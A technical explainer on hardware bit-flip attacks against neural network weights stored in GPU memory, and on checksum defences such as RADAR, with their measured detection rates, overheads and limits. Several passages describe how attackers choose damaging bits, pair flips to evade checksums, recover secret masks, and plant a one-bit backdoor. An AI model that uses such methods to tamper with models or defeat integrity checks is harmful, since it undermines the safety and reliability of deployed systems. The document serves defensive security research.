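# Hash checks on neural network weights in external memory, and why they miss tampering inside the chip

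## Where weights are stored and how bits in external memory are flipped

A trained neural network consists mostly of numbers called weights, which set how strongly each input to a layer affects each output. A large model has billions of weights, and the accelerator that does the arithmetic (a GPU, a TPU or a custom chip) rarely has room for them all, so they sit in separate memory chips beside it. Someone who changes a few bits in those memory chips can change what the network does without altering its code or inputs.

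One defence is to compute a short value from the clean weights before deployment and store it as a trusted reference, called the golden signature. The value can be a checksum, which uses simple arithmetic and offers no general protection against forgery, or a hash, which is designed so that any change in the data is likely to change the result. The system later repeats the computation on the weights in memory and compares the two values, and a mismatch shows that something has changed. How much assurance a match gives depends on the checking point, which is the place between memory and multiplier where the system reads the bytes for the check, and on what can still happen to the weights after that point.

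### From the memory chip to the multiplier

On an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory, an 8-bit weight is stored as eight small charges in dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), one per bit. According to *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025), twelve DRAM chips surround the processor, and their cells form banks of 16,000 to 32,000 rows, each one or two kilobytes long. To fetch the weight, a memory controller on the processor opens the entire row, which copies its contents into a row buffer inside the DRAM chip. The controller then reads the part it needs over the memory bus, which is 384 bits wide on this card.

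Inside the processor, the weight goes first into a large cache shared by the whole chip and then, usually, into a small one next to the cores. Both are made of static memory (SRAM). Purpose-built accelerators tend to use buffers for this. A multiplier then multiplies the weight by an input value, and an adder adds the product to a running sum. On a similar card, the RTX 3090, a read takes about 20 nanoseconds from the small cache, 100 from the large one and 300 from DRAM.

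Keeping everything on the chip would be faster and safer, but large models don't fit. A model with 14 billion weights needs 14 gigabytes at 8 bits each and 28 gigabytes at 16 bits, while GPU caches hold between a few megabytes and a few hundred. SRAM typically uses six transistors per bit, where DRAM uses one transistor and a capacitor, so adding a little more cache won't close the gap. A few exceptional, wafer-sized chips do carry tens of gigabytes of SRAM. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*, a survey of attacks on accelerators (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025), likewise explains that DRAM serves as main memory because the weights and intermediate results don't fit anywhere else.

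The chip loads a slice of the weights from DRAM, uses it, overwrites it with the next slice, and loads the first slice again on the next pass. An ordinary language model goes through nearly all its weights for every word fragment it produces. A bit that flips in DRAM therefore carries into every later pass until somebody reloads the model from disk.

### What one flipped bit does to a number

To save space and time, many systems store each weight as a small integer, here usually 8 bits in two's complement, the standard encoding for signed integers. The eight bits b₇ to b₀ stand for

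value = −128·b₇ + 64·b₆ + 32·b₅ + 16·b₄ + 8·b₃ + 4·b₂ + 2·b₁ + b₀

The number 5 is stored as 00000101 (4 + 1). Flipping the lowest bit changes it to 4, and flipping the second-highest changes it to 69. Flipping the highest bit, called the most significant bit (MSB), gives 10000101, which is −128 + 5 = −123.

The stored integer counts steps, and each layer has its own step size. *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan) sets the step to the largest weight in the layer divided by 127. If the largest weight is 0.5, a stored 5 means about 0.02, a weight that hardly matters. Flipping its most significant bit turns the 5 into −123, or about −0.48, which has the opposite sign and is nearly as large in magnitude as any weight in the layer. No single flip can move a weight further than this. Flipping the most significant bit always moves the value by exactly 128 steps, and the result always stays between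 −128 and 127.

Floating-point weights have no such limit. They consist of a sign bit, exponent bits that set the scale, and fraction bits (the mantissa) that set the exact value within that scale. *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) gives the example of 0.5 in the 16-bit format FP16. Flipping the last fraction bit gives 0.500488, flipping the sign bit gives −0.5, and flipping the top exponent bit gives 32,768.

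### Who can reach the bits

Lee and colleagues sort attackers by how much of the hardware the defender can still trust. The weakest attacker cannot observe or touch the accelerator but can reach the parts around it. With physical access to the board, this attacker might aim a laser or an electromagnetic pulse at a DRAM chip, or tap the bus and alter data in transit. Without physical access, the attacker can use Rowhammer, described below. A stronger attacker can disturb the accelerator itself while it computes, for example by glitching its clock or power supply. The strongest attacker has inserted a hardware trojan, a hidden circuit that does harm when triggered, during the chip's design or manufacture. Hashing the weights in memory is a defense against the weakest attacker, who can reach only the off-chip parts.

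Whether high-bandwidth memory (HBM) should be trusted like on-chip memory depends on the attack. HBM is DRAM on its own dies, stacked inside the same package as the accelerator. Lee and colleagues note that some GPU security designs trust it as if it were on the chip, because an attacker can't easily probe a bus inside a package. But Rowhammer needs no probe, and laboratory tests cited in *GPUHammer* have produced Rowhammer flips in HBM2, an older generation.

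Someone with administrator rights on the host computer can also overwrite the weights directly, without a hardware attack. A hash over the weights detects this as it would a flipped bit, provided the intruder hasn't also replaced the golden signature.

### Rowhammer

DRAM cells leak charge, so the memory controller has to refresh every row many times a second to preserve the data. In the A6000's GDDR6 memory, each row needs a refresh at least every 32 milliseconds. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that repeatedly opening one row makes the cells in neighbouring rows leak faster. If the row is opened enough times between two refreshes, some bits in the neighbouring rows flip.

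This is a security problem because the attacker reads only memory that the operating system allows them to read. Access rules control which addresses a program may use, but they don't protect the charge in the next row. The effect has also become easier to produce as cells have shrunk. In the measurements that *GPUHammer* collects, the number of row openings needed for a first flip fell from 139,000 in DDR3 memory to about 10,000 in DDR4 and 4,800 in the low-power memory of phones. On the A6000 it was about 12,300.

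An attacker can flip bits only in weak cells, whose locations depend on manufacturing variation, and each weak cell tends to flip in only one direction. To change a particular weight, the attacker must find a weak cell and then arrange for the victim's data to be stored there. This is plausible when several customers share a GPU and memory is reassigned between them, but much less so otherwise.

Manufacturers responded with target row refresh, a circuit in the DRAM chip that monitors for rows opened unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. It can track only a limited number of rows at once. Researchers have found access patterns that evade it on DDR4, on DDR5 and, since 2025, on GPU memory.

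### Choosing the bits that matter

Early work on flipping bits in neural networks concentrated on floating-point weights, which are easy to attack because flipping the top exponent bit of almost any weight makes the output extremely large. Integer weights seemed much more resistant to bit flips. Rakin and colleagues flipped 100 random bits in an 8-bit version of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

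Seven in eight random flips miss the most significant bit and shift a weight by 64 steps or fewer, often by one or two. Most weights also matter little. Each output is a sum over hundreds or thousands of products, so one wrong term tends to change the total very little.

Their 2019 paper showed that this sturdiness holds only against random flips. An attacker wants the set of flips, within a small budget, that raises the network's loss (its measure of error) the most. Trying every combination is infeasible, since ResNet-18 has about 93 million weight bits, which form over four quadrillion pairs alone. Their method, progressive bit search, narrows the options using gradients, the rates at which the loss changes as each weight changes. The attack computes the same gradients that training uses to lower the loss, but uses them to raise it.

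By the chain rule, the gradient for a bit is the gradient for its weight times the bit's place value, which is 1 step for the lowest bit and −128 steps for the MSB. Within one weight, the MSB therefore scores 128 times as high as the lowest bit. The sign of the gradient shows which bit value does damage, and flipping a bit that already has that value doesn't help the attacker.

However, a gradient gives only a straight-line estimate, which may be inaccurate for a jump as large as 128 steps, so the search also measures the effect of flips directly. In each layer, it flips the most promising bit, measures the loss on a sample of inputs and restores the bit. It then reapplies the flip that gave the highest loss, recomputes the gradients and starts the next round. The attacker needs a full copy of the weights but no training data or labels. A few hundred sample images are enough, with the undamaged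 network's outputs as the reference.

Rakin and colleagues flipped bits in a software simulation and assumed that Rowhammer could do the same in hardware. Flipping 13 bits cut ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet, a test with a thousand image categories, from 69.8% to 0.1%, the level of random guessing. ResNet-50 needed 11 flips out of about 204 million bits, and the older AlexNet needed 17 out of 489 million. These are medians over five runs.

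It is less clear why so few flips are enough. Rakin and colleagues suspect that an error introduced early grows as later layers process it. In one small classifier (VGG16 on CIFAR-10, a ten-category test), 20 flips in the first layer cut accuracy to about 10%, while 20 in the last layer left it at about 85%. They concede that this can't be the whole explanation, because in ResNets the chosen bits are spread fairly evenly over the layers. Storing weights in 4 or 6 bits instead of 8 made no clear difference. Neither did training the network on examples of the attack, presumably because a network with 93 million bits still has too many others that can be flipped. They thought an integrity check on the weights followed by correction would work, but that covering every bit would add very high overhead. Much of the later work on checksums tries to reduce that overhead, partly by exploiting the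 fact that the search mostly selects MSBs.

Language models have hundreds of times as many weights, but this has not made them safe. Guo and colleagues searched seven models of 1.7 to 14 billion weights for single bits that would be fatal to the model if flipped. They scored weights by multiplying each weight's gradient by the largest change that one flip can cause while keeping the weight within its layer's normal range. This limit helps the attack avoid detection, since a weight of 32,768 among fractions is easy to spot and may crash the program.

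In the 16-bit format BF16, one flip was enough in every model. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 68% to 0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam over 57 subjects, and Qwen3-14B fell from 77% to 0%. Guessing would score 25%, so the damaged models had presumably stopped giving usable answers. The attack was a little harder with 8-bit weights. A single flip among the integer weights was enough in 11 of 14 combinations of model and test, while Gemma 3 12B took five flips to fall from 64% to 4% on MMLU. The scores are imprecise because they come from 100 questions and the best of three runs, but sampling error does not explain a fall to zero. By comparison, the 2019 search, adapted to Llama 3 8B with 8-bit weights, needed three flips.

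A bit flip that keeps a weight within its layer's normal range gets past a filter for implausible values, but a hash check catches it because it compares the exact bytes. Checking only the most sensitive layer would still leave the model open to attack. In Llama 3.1 8B, most of the bits that could ruin the model when flipped were in one component of one early layer. When Guo and colleagues excluded that component, their search still found 18 single flips elsewhere that took accuracy to near zero. They tested only the hundred best candidates in each round, so the true number is probably higher.

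Attackers can have goals other than ruining accuracy. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) uses flips to make language models generate endlessly, which ties up the machine, and *TFL* (2026) presents a targeted bit-flip attack on a large language model. Rakin and colleagues, and later Guo and colleagues, changed the bits in software.

### Flips in real GPU memory

Until 2025, nobody had shown Rowhammer working on the memory of a separate graphics card, where most large models run. There was reason to think it might not, because GPU memory takes about four times as long to respond as CPU memory, is refreshed more often, and has a secret row layout. *GPUHammer* demonstrated the attack on an A6000 with error correction switched off, producing eight bit flips across the four banks tested, after about 30 hours of hammering per bank.

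The eight bit flips were enough to ruin the accuracy of five image classifiers with FP16 weights. Two of the weak cells lined up with the top exponent bit of an FP16 number, and one flip in such a cell cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 80.26% to 0.08%. The other four classifiers also lost nearly all their accuracy. The attacker could not choose which weight to hit, so Lin and colleagues shifted the model's position in memory at random up to 50 times and reported the worst result. Eight tries were typically enough to destroy over 99% of the original accuracy. Two other weak cells lined up with fraction bits, and flips there changed average accuracy only from 71.26% to 71.24%. With 32-bit weights, none of the eight flips landed on the top exponent bit, and the attack had little effect.

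Several teams followed within a year. Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* describes two attacks from spring 2026, GDDRHammer and GeForge, developed independently by separate teams. Both flipped bits in GPU memory to gain control of the host computer's memory, but they worked only with the IOMMU off. (The IOMMU restricts which parts of host memory a device may touch.) A third attack, GPUBreach, succeeded with the IOMMU on. All three corrupted the GPU's page tables, which record which program owns which memory, and left the weights unchanged. This is arguably worse for weight checks than a broken classifier, because an attacker who controls the host may be able to replace the golden signature or switch the check off.

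The number of flips remained small compared with CPU memory until Lin, Qu and colleagues found a way to hammer much more intensely in *GPUThor* (2026). They compiled the following counts, which were all measured with error correction off and extrapolated from a few banks.

| Attack | GPU | Flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 |
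| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000 | 72,768 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4500 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 377,552 |

On the A6000, this raises the density of weak bits from one in about 500 million to one in about 75,000. On the A5000, it is about one in 23,000. If weak cells are spread evenly, a layer of ten million 8-bit weights on the A5000 would occupy about 3,500 of them, and about 440 of those would hold an MSB. The attacker with eight flips had to hope that one of them hit something important. With thousands to choose from, a gradient search over the reachable bits starts to look practical, although the *GPUThor* demonstrations again targeted page tables.

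*GPUHammer* produced no flips on an A100, which has HBM2e, or on a laptop RTX 3080 with GDDR6, and *GPUThor* produced none on the HBM, GDDR6X and newer GDDR6 cards it covered. These results are limited evidence that the cards are safe. According to the *GPUHammer* project page, samples stay small because GPU memory is soldered to the board, so researchers can't swap modules as they do with CPUs. The number of flips found on the A6000 also rose from 16 per gigabyte to over 100,000 in about a year, with no change to the hardware.

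### What error-correcting memory achieves

The standard protection against flipped bits is an error-correcting code (ECC). The memory stores a few extra check bits with each block of data, and on every read the controller recomputes them and compares the results with the stored bits. The pattern of mismatches, called the syndrome, is different for each possible single-bit error, so the controller can identify the flipped bit and flip it back. Two flips produce a syndrome that matches no single-bit error, so the controller reports an error it cannot correct. This scheme is called single error correction, double error detection (SECDED). Three flips can produce the same syndrome as one flip elsewhere, in which case the controller flips a fourth bit that was correct and logs a corrected error.

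NVIDIA does not publish the error-correcting code (ECC) its GPUs use. From the behaviour of the A6000, *GPUThor* infers one check byte for every 16 bytes of data, which takes up 6.25% of the memory. *GPUHammer* measured that ECC slows machine-learning workloads by 3% to 10%. Probably for these reasons, GPUs with GDDR memory often ship with ECC off, and *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) reports that tenants can commonly turn it off themselves. HBM2e, HBM3 and GDDR7 chips have an additional error-correcting code built into the memory die.

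After *GPUHammer*, NVIDIA told customers to switch ECC on for workstation and data-centre cards from the Volta generation through Blackwell, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. This was good advice for the attacks of the time, which flipped isolated bits that ECC could repair. *GPUThor* flips bits at a high enough rate that some 16-byte blocks contain two or three flips. On the A6000 with ECC on, Lin and colleagues recorded 94 uncorrectable errors in four banks and one silent error, a triple flip that the controller miscorrected. They could switch ECC on only for the A6000, because they rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that doesn't offer the option, so The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) is wrong to say that the attack defeated ECC on all four.

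The harm depends on whether the attacker wants to disrupt the GPU or take over the host. An uncorrectable error halts every program on these GPUs until someone resets the card, and the researchers could force one about every hour. They also found that programs keep running for about 10 milliseconds after the error, long enough to take over the host if the IOMMU is off. The silent error let them take over the host even with the IOMMU on.

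ECC still prevents nearly all bit flips from altering weights unnoticed. Hammering four banks of the same card caused about 57,000 flips without ECC but only one silent error with it, and that one took days. The two campaigns differed in other ways, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but it is a strong reason to leave ECC on. ECC is not enough on its own, though, because researchers have also defeated it on DDR3, DDR4 and DDR5.

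NVIDIA gave the same advice in its revised guidance of August 2026, which OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computing power for scientists, passed on to its members. NVIDIA recommends combining ECC with IOMMU isolation, monitoring error counts, and reviewing who shares a GPU with whom, and it warns against treating ECC as a complete fix. Monitoring is limited because the A6000's counter of corrected errors largely stops rising after a few thousand. Giving each customer a separate GPU, or a separate partition of one GPU's memory channels, blocks attacks on a neighbour's weights more directly, because the attacker's rows and the victim's then never share a bank. Stronger error-correcting codes and DRAM that counts how often each row is opened would give even more protection, but they need new hardware.

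A hash over the weights would very probably detect a weight that ECC has silently miscorrected, because the check reads the same miscorrected bytes that the multiplier would get, and those bytes no longer match the golden signature. The Next Web describes such a weight as one that nobody will find, which is true of a system that relies on ECC alone.

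## Checksums over small groups of weights

In 2019 Rakin and colleagues thought that checking every weight bit would add too much overhead. In *RADAR*, Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021) tried to design a check with low enough overhead to run every time the network processes an input, by concentrating on the bits that the attack tends to choose. They divide the weights into groups and store a two-bit golden signature for each group. When weights arrive in the on-chip cache from DRAM, the processor recomputes the signatures. If one doesn't match, the processor sets every weight in that group to zero and continues. The scheme assumes that the attacker can't alter the operating system's kernel or the on-chip memory, which holds the signatures.

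### Which bits the attack picks

Li and colleagues first ran progressive bit search, the gradient-guided attack from 2019, to see where it flips bits. They attacked each of two image classifiers with 8-bit weights 100 times, flipping ten bits per attack. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of ResNet-20, a small network, fell from 90.15% to 18.01%. On ImageNet, the accuracy of ResNet-18 fell from 69.79% to 0.18%.

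All 1,000 flips on ResNet-20 hit the most significant bit (MSB) of a weight. On ResNet-18 only 913 did, so Li and colleagues exaggerate slightly when they write that the attack always chooses the MSB. On ResNet-20, 844 of the 1,000 targeted weights were small, within 32 steps of zero. Flipping the MSB of such a weight changes its sign and puts it at least 96 steps from zero. On ResNet-18, 897 of the MSB flips turned a 1 into a 0, which makes a negative weight positive. Li and colleagues think the attack does damage through the size of these changes, which directly alter the output of the ReLU, a function that passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero.

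The flips were also scattered, so when groups are small relative to the network, hardly any group contains two of them. A check that reliably detects one flipped MSB per group would therefore catch most of this attack's flips, and it needs very little storage.

### How RADAR computes a signature

Each group contains G weights, and G ranged from 4 to 1,024 in the experiments. RADAR picks weights that are spaced apart in the layer. For example, it might split a layer of 128 weights into eight groups of 16, with the first group containing weights 0, 8, 16 and so on up to 120. This interleaving puts bit flips that are close together into different groups. The spacing can be secret and can differ between layers.

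Each layer also has a secret 16-bit key, the mask, which determines which weights enter the sum with their sign reversed. Sixteen bits can't cover a group of 512 weights, so the pattern has to repeat. The sum and the two signature bits are

M = ±w₁ ± w₂ ± … ± w_G

S_A = ⌊M/256⌋ mod 2

S_B = ⌊M/128⌋ mod 2

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, for negative numbers too. In binary, S_A and S_B are simply two neighbouring bits of M, so the hardware needs an adder but no division.

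Flipping one MSB changes M by 128 and ⌊M/128⌋ by one, so S_B always changes. Two MSB flips in the same group either cancel out or change M by 256, which changes S_A. The table shows what happens to a group with the weights 5, −3, 12 and 20.

| Mask | Flipped bits | M | S_A S_B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 34 | 00 | Golden signature |
| None | MSB of 5 | −94 | 11 | Caught |
| None | MSBs of 5 and −3 | 34 | 00 | Missed |
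| None | Second-highest bit of 5 | 98 | 00 | Missed |
| −3 negated | None | 40 | 00 | Golden signature |
| −3 negated | MSBs of 5 and −3 | −216 | 10 | Caught |

Without a mask, flipping the MSBs of 5 and −3 turns them into −123 and 125. The first falls by 128 and the second rises by 128, so the sum stays at 34. When the mask negates −3, both changes move M in the same direction.

The mask only makes the cancelling pairs hard to predict; it doesn't remove them. If the mask had negated 12 instead, M would be 10, and flipping the MSBs of 5 and 12 would leave it at 10. RADAR always catches an odd number of MSB flips in one group, but if the attacker doesn't know the mask, any even number has a one-in-two chance of leaving the signature unchanged.

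Lower bits get much weaker protection. Flipping the second-highest bit changes M by 64, which alters the signature only if M crosses a multiple of 128. If M is equally likely to lie anywhere between two consecutive multiples, this happens half the time. The chance is a quarter for the next bit down and 1 in 128 for the lowest.

### How many flips RADAR finds

On ResNet-18, RADAR with interleaving detected about 96% of flips on average. Most of the undetected flips may be among the 8.7% that hit a bit other than the MSB. If those mostly hit the second-highest bit, RADAR would miss about half of them, or roughly 4% of all flips.

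On ResNet-20 without interleaving, the checksums detected nearly all ten flips with the smallest groups but only about seven with groups of 64, because more of the flips shared a group. Interleaving recovered part of this loss.

Li and colleagues also flipped ten random MSBs at a time in a layer of 512 weights and repeated this a million times. RADAR missed the attack about once in 100,000 rounds with groups of 32 weights and about once in a million with groups of 16. A simple calculation gives rates of the same order. For all ten flips to escape detection, every affected group must contain an even number of them, and each such group then has a one-in-two chance of raising no alarm. The rate for groups of 16 is based on very few misses, but the calculation makes it plausible.

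The results vary more on other kinds of network. In *Crossfire*, Kummer, Moustafa and colleagues (2025) retested RADAR on graph neural networks that predict the properties of molecules, with 5 to 55 flips per attack. RADAR detected nearly every attack, but it found only 63% to 99% of the individual flips, depending on the dataset and the attack.

### Recovery by setting groups to zero

A system that detects tampering could stop and reload the weights from a clean copy. Li and colleagues wanted to avoid the delay, so they set flagged groups to zero instead. This works reasonably well because most weights are close to zero anyway, so replacing a group with zeros does less harm than leaving in one weight that is off by 128 steps. These are their results for ten flips, with interleaving:

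| Network | Clean accuracy | After the attack | Group size | After zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 90.15% | 18.01% | 8 | 81.07% |
| ResNet-20 | 90.15% | 18.01% | 16 | 77.96% |
| ResNet-20 | 90.15% | 18.01% | 32 | 61.32% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.79% | 0.18% | 128 | 66.33% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.79% | 0.18% | 256 | 64.96% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.79% | 0.18% | 512 | 60.69% |

In Li and colleagues' measurements, accuracy on ResNet-18 recovers to at most 67.51% after five flips and 66.33% after ten. These results don't support the claim in their abstract that accuracy returns to above 69%, which would be almost complete recovery. The introduction gives a more accurate figure of above 60% for groups of 512, the size they recommend for ResNet-18.

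Zeroing ten groups of 512 removes at most 5,120 of ResNet-18's 11.7 million weights, yet accuracy ends up nine points below the clean network's. Some of that loss presumably comes from bit flips that RADAR missed, and some from zeroing useful weights in sensitive parts of the network. Li and colleagues don't separate the two effects.

Smaller groups lose fewer good weights but need more signatures. Reducing the group size from 512 to 128 weights would quadruple the storage on ResNet-18, from 5.6 to about 22 kilobytes, for a gain of almost six points.

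Zeroing also leaves the operator with an untested network. RADAR did not restore the original weights in any of the runs by Kummer and colleagues. Prediction quality mostly recovered, but not always. On a dataset about HIV inhibition, an attack designed for graph networks cut the score from 0.71 to 0.53 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), and zeroing raised it only to 0.58.

### Cost compared with CRC and Hamming codes

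The cyclic redundancy check (CRC) and the Hamming code are standard codes for detecting changed data. A CRC treats the data as one long binary number, divides it by a fixed number using carry-free arithmetic, and stores the remainder. A Hamming code stores several parity bits, each computed over a different, overlapping subset of the data. Suitable versions of both detect any one or two bit flips in a group. They need 7 bits for a group of 8 weights and 13 bits for a group of 512, while RADAR needs 2 bits per group.

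Li and colleagues compared the running times in a simulation of an eight-core Arm processor at 1 GHz. Without any check, processing one image took 66.3 milliseconds on ResNet-20 and 3.268 seconds on ResNet-18.

| Network and group size | Check | Added time | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, groups of 8 | RADAR | 3.5 ms (5%) | 8.2 KB |
| ResNet-20, groups of 8 | CRC | 17.9 ms (27%) | 28.7 KB |
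| ResNet-18, groups of 512 | RADAR | 60 ms (2%) | 5.6 KB |
| ResNet-18, groups of 512 | CRC | 317 ms (10%) | 36.4 KB |
| ResNet-18, groups of 512 | CRC on MSBs only | 315 ms (10%) | 28.0 KB |

Li and colleagues advertise an overhead of less than 1%, based on the 0.58% measured for ResNet-18 without interleaving. With interleaving, which their best detection and recovery results depend on, the overhead is 1.83%.

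RADAR clearly needs less time and storage, but the CRC detects more and would catch both of the missed changes in the worked example. The CRC's 36.4 kilobytes are about 0.3% of the size of ResNet-18, which is a lot for the simulated processor, with its 64-kilobyte second-level cache, but very little for a GPU with megabytes of cache. The time comparison also depends on the hardware, since software on a small core computes a CRC slowly, while a dedicated circuit can compute it as the data streams past. However, a CRC has the same basic limitation as RADAR's sum against a deliberate attacker, because anyone who knows the divisor can find a set of three or more flips that leaves the remainder unchanged.

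### When the attacker knows the scheme

Li and colleagues tested two ways to evade RADAR on ResNet-20. They assumed that the attacker knows a checksum protects the MSBs but does not know the mask or the interleaving.

One way to evade the checksum is to pair each damaging flip with a second flip in the opposite direction, in what the attacker believes is the same group, for 20 flips in total. Detection dropped sharply without interleaving, and zeroing recovered much less accuracy. When the groups were interleaved, the attacker guessed them wrongly, and detection stayed close to its usual level.

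The attacker can also avoid the MSBs. Flipping only second-highest bits took about 30 flips to do as much damage as 10 MSB flips. Li and colleagues counter this with a third signature bit, ⌊M/64⌋ mod 2, which always changes when a single second-highest bit flips. The extra bit increases signature storage by half. An attacker could then target the third-highest bits, but would need even more flips.

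Both defences depend on secrets and on storage that the attacker can't reach. Velčický, Breier and colleagues (2024), in *DeepNcode*, object that one more fault breaks RADAR if the attacker can also alter the stored signature. Sometimes two more faults are needed. In the worked example, flipping the MSB of 5 changed the signature from 00 to 11, so the attacker would have to flip both stored bits. The objection still holds for any system that keeps its signatures in DRAM next to the weights.

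An attacker who can read the signatures may be able to work out the mask and spacing from them alone. The mask has only 65,536 possible values, and this kind of attacker already has a copy of the weights. A short program could compute the signatures for every mask and a range of plausible spacings, and find which combination matches the stored ones.

### What one missed flip can do

Whether 9.6 out of 10 is good enough depends on what the system does after an alarm. If any alarm makes it stop and reload the weights, finding one flip is enough, and RADAR very rarely misses all ten flips in an attack. If it zeroes the flagged groups and continues, the missed flips stay in the network until the next reload. If misses are independent, an average of 0.4 missed flips per attack means that about one attack in three leaves at least one flip behind.

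How much this matters depends on the network. ResNet-18 usually remains usable after a single flip, and even five flips leave it at 5.66% accuracy, well above guessing. But Guo and colleagues found that single flips reduced many language models' scores to zero.

The damage can also be invisible. The attack in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* flips one bit to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the network give an answer the attacker chose. It worked 99.6% of the time on average. The targets were networks with floating-point weights, which RADAR's integer sums don't cover as they stand. The result still shows that average detection rates can mislead, because an attacker who needs only one flip cares about the chance that the check catches that particular flip. RADAR catches a lone MSB flip 100% of the time and a lone flip of any other bit at most about 50% of the time.

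### Row sums and parity hidden in the weights

Kummer and colleagues' defence adds up each row and each column of a layer's weight matrix and stores a two-byte hash of each sum. A single changed weight alters one row sum and one column sum, which together identify the weight, whereas RADAR can only identify the group it belongs to.

Row and column checksums locate changed weights less precisely when there are several flips. Two changed weights in different rows and columns give four crossing points, two of which are unchanged weights. Four MSB flips at the corners of a rectangle, in alternating directions, cancel in every row and column, so a separate hash over the whole layer is needed to detect them. To make zeroing flagged weights less harmful, Kummer and colleagues first set the smallest 75% of the weights to zero, so an attacked weight was often already zero before the attack. Their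 system restored the exact original weights in 28% to 95% of runs against progressive bit search, depending on the dataset.

Row sums can also check a multiplication. If X is the matrix of inputs and W the matrix of weights, the row sums of XW must equal X times the row sums of W. When the row sums of W come from the clean weights, a mismatch can reveal altered weights as well as arithmetic errors. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) describes a version that adds up the inputs instead and multiplies that total by W. Both sides of that comparison use the same W, so the check misses a weight that changed in DRAM beforehand.

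Floating-point rounding makes the two sides of the check differ slightly even when nothing is wrong, so the check needs a tolerance, and it misses changes small enough to fall within it. In tests on BF16 products, *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) found that a row-sum check caught 77% of single sign-bit flips on average, but at most one in 200 single flips in the low fraction bits.

A parity bit can check each weight separately. *Zero Memory Overhead Approach for Protecting Vision Transformer Parameters against Bit-flip Faults* (Baradaran, Baradaran and colleagues, 2025) uses the lowest bit of each 32-bit floating-point weight, which hardly affects accuracy. Before deployment, this bit is flipped where necessary so that every weight contains an even number of 1s. An odd number later reveals a fault, and the system sets that weight to zero. This takes no extra memory, and a mistaken correction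 zeroes one weight instead of a group.

They tested nine image classifiers built as transformers, the architecture that language models also use. The networks tolerated up to a thousand times as many random flips as before. But the tests excluded the top exponent bit because flipping it often produces infinities, and that is the bit an attacker would want to flip. Parity catches that flip on its own, but an attacker can hide it by also flipping the lowest bit of the same weight, since parity doesn't depend on a secret.

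8-bit weights also have some spare room. According to *In-Place Zero-Space Memory Protection for CNN* (2019), more than 99% of the weights in several image classifiers lie less than 64 steps from zero. The second-highest bit of such a weight only repeats the sign bit, so it can hold other data. Seven of these bits, spread over eight weights, are enough for a SECDED error-correcting code. *SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) ties hidden parity of this kind to a secret key.

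### Tests on language models

RADAR's original tests covered two small image classifiers. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested it on eight language models with 125 million to 14 billion weights, using 8-bit weights and groups of 512. They were promoting a competing defence, which spreads the influence of sensitive weights over many others, but they describe their version of RADAR in enough detail for readers to judge the comparison.

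Liu and Chen measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. The clean 7-billion-weight models scored between 5 and 7, and any score above 100 counted as a failure. Under progressive bit search, the undefended models failed after 2 to 18 flips. RADAR delayed failure on several models, but all eight failed within 100 flips. This test is somewhat unfair to RADAR because it measures how well a model copes with repeated zeroing, whereas a system that reloaded its weights at the first alarm would never have accumulated 100 flips.

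The test with an attacker who knows the mask and the interleaving is more serious. Liu and Chen started with three MSB flips, each of which ruins a model by itself. One of them raises the perplexity of Qwen2.5-7B from 6 to 428,000. RADAR would catch this lone MSB flip. They then added a second flip in the same group that kept the checksum unchanged, so the signature still matched, and perplexity was 429,000. The same method worked on the other two models. The group has 511 other weights to choose from, so it is presumably easy to find one whose flip has little effect on the output.

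RADAR made models much more likely to fail under dense random flips. Liu and Chen flipped each weight bit with a probability of 0.0003, which meant 0.9 to 15.7 million flips per model. The four models they tested failed in 0.1% to 3.4% of trials when undefended, but in every trial with RADAR. Given the detection chances above, roughly a quarter of all groups should raise an alarm at this density, so RADAR would zero about a quarter of the weights. No known attack flips that many bits, but the density is only about seven times that of the weak bits GPUThor found on an RTX A5000. A system that zeroes groups should at least stop once the number of alarms passes some limit.

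Cost is a further obstacle. On an NVIDIA H200, a data-centre GPU, the signatures took up only 0.049% extra storage, but the extra time depended on what the model was doing:

| Model | Reading the prompt | Generating text |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | +2.2% | −1.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +3.4% | +31.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +4.4% | +123.0% |
| Mistral Nemo | +4.9% | +130.8% |

The GPU uses each weight for thousands of word fragments at once while reading a prompt, so one extra addition per weight adds little time. While generating, it produces one fragment at a time for each of the eight users in this test and spends most of its time fetching weights from memory. Liu and Chen's software reads the weights once to add them up and again to multiply them, which roughly doubles the memory traffic. *Not All Errors Are Equal* gives the same reason for applying checksums only to selected layers. A circuit that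 added up the weights on their way to the multiplier could avoid the second read, so these figures measure the overhead of software checksums on this GPU and don't contradict the 2% from 2021.

The expected overhead has also limited testing. *BitHydra* (2025), an attack that makes language models produce very long answers, was tested against two other kinds of defence but no detection scheme, on the grounds that detection adds too much overhead for large models. Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *LM-Fix*, likewise argue that checks designed for small networks don't scale. They run a fixed test input through the model and compare its output with a stored reference. This method caught more than 94% of random single-bit flips and added about 1% to 7.7% to the running time.

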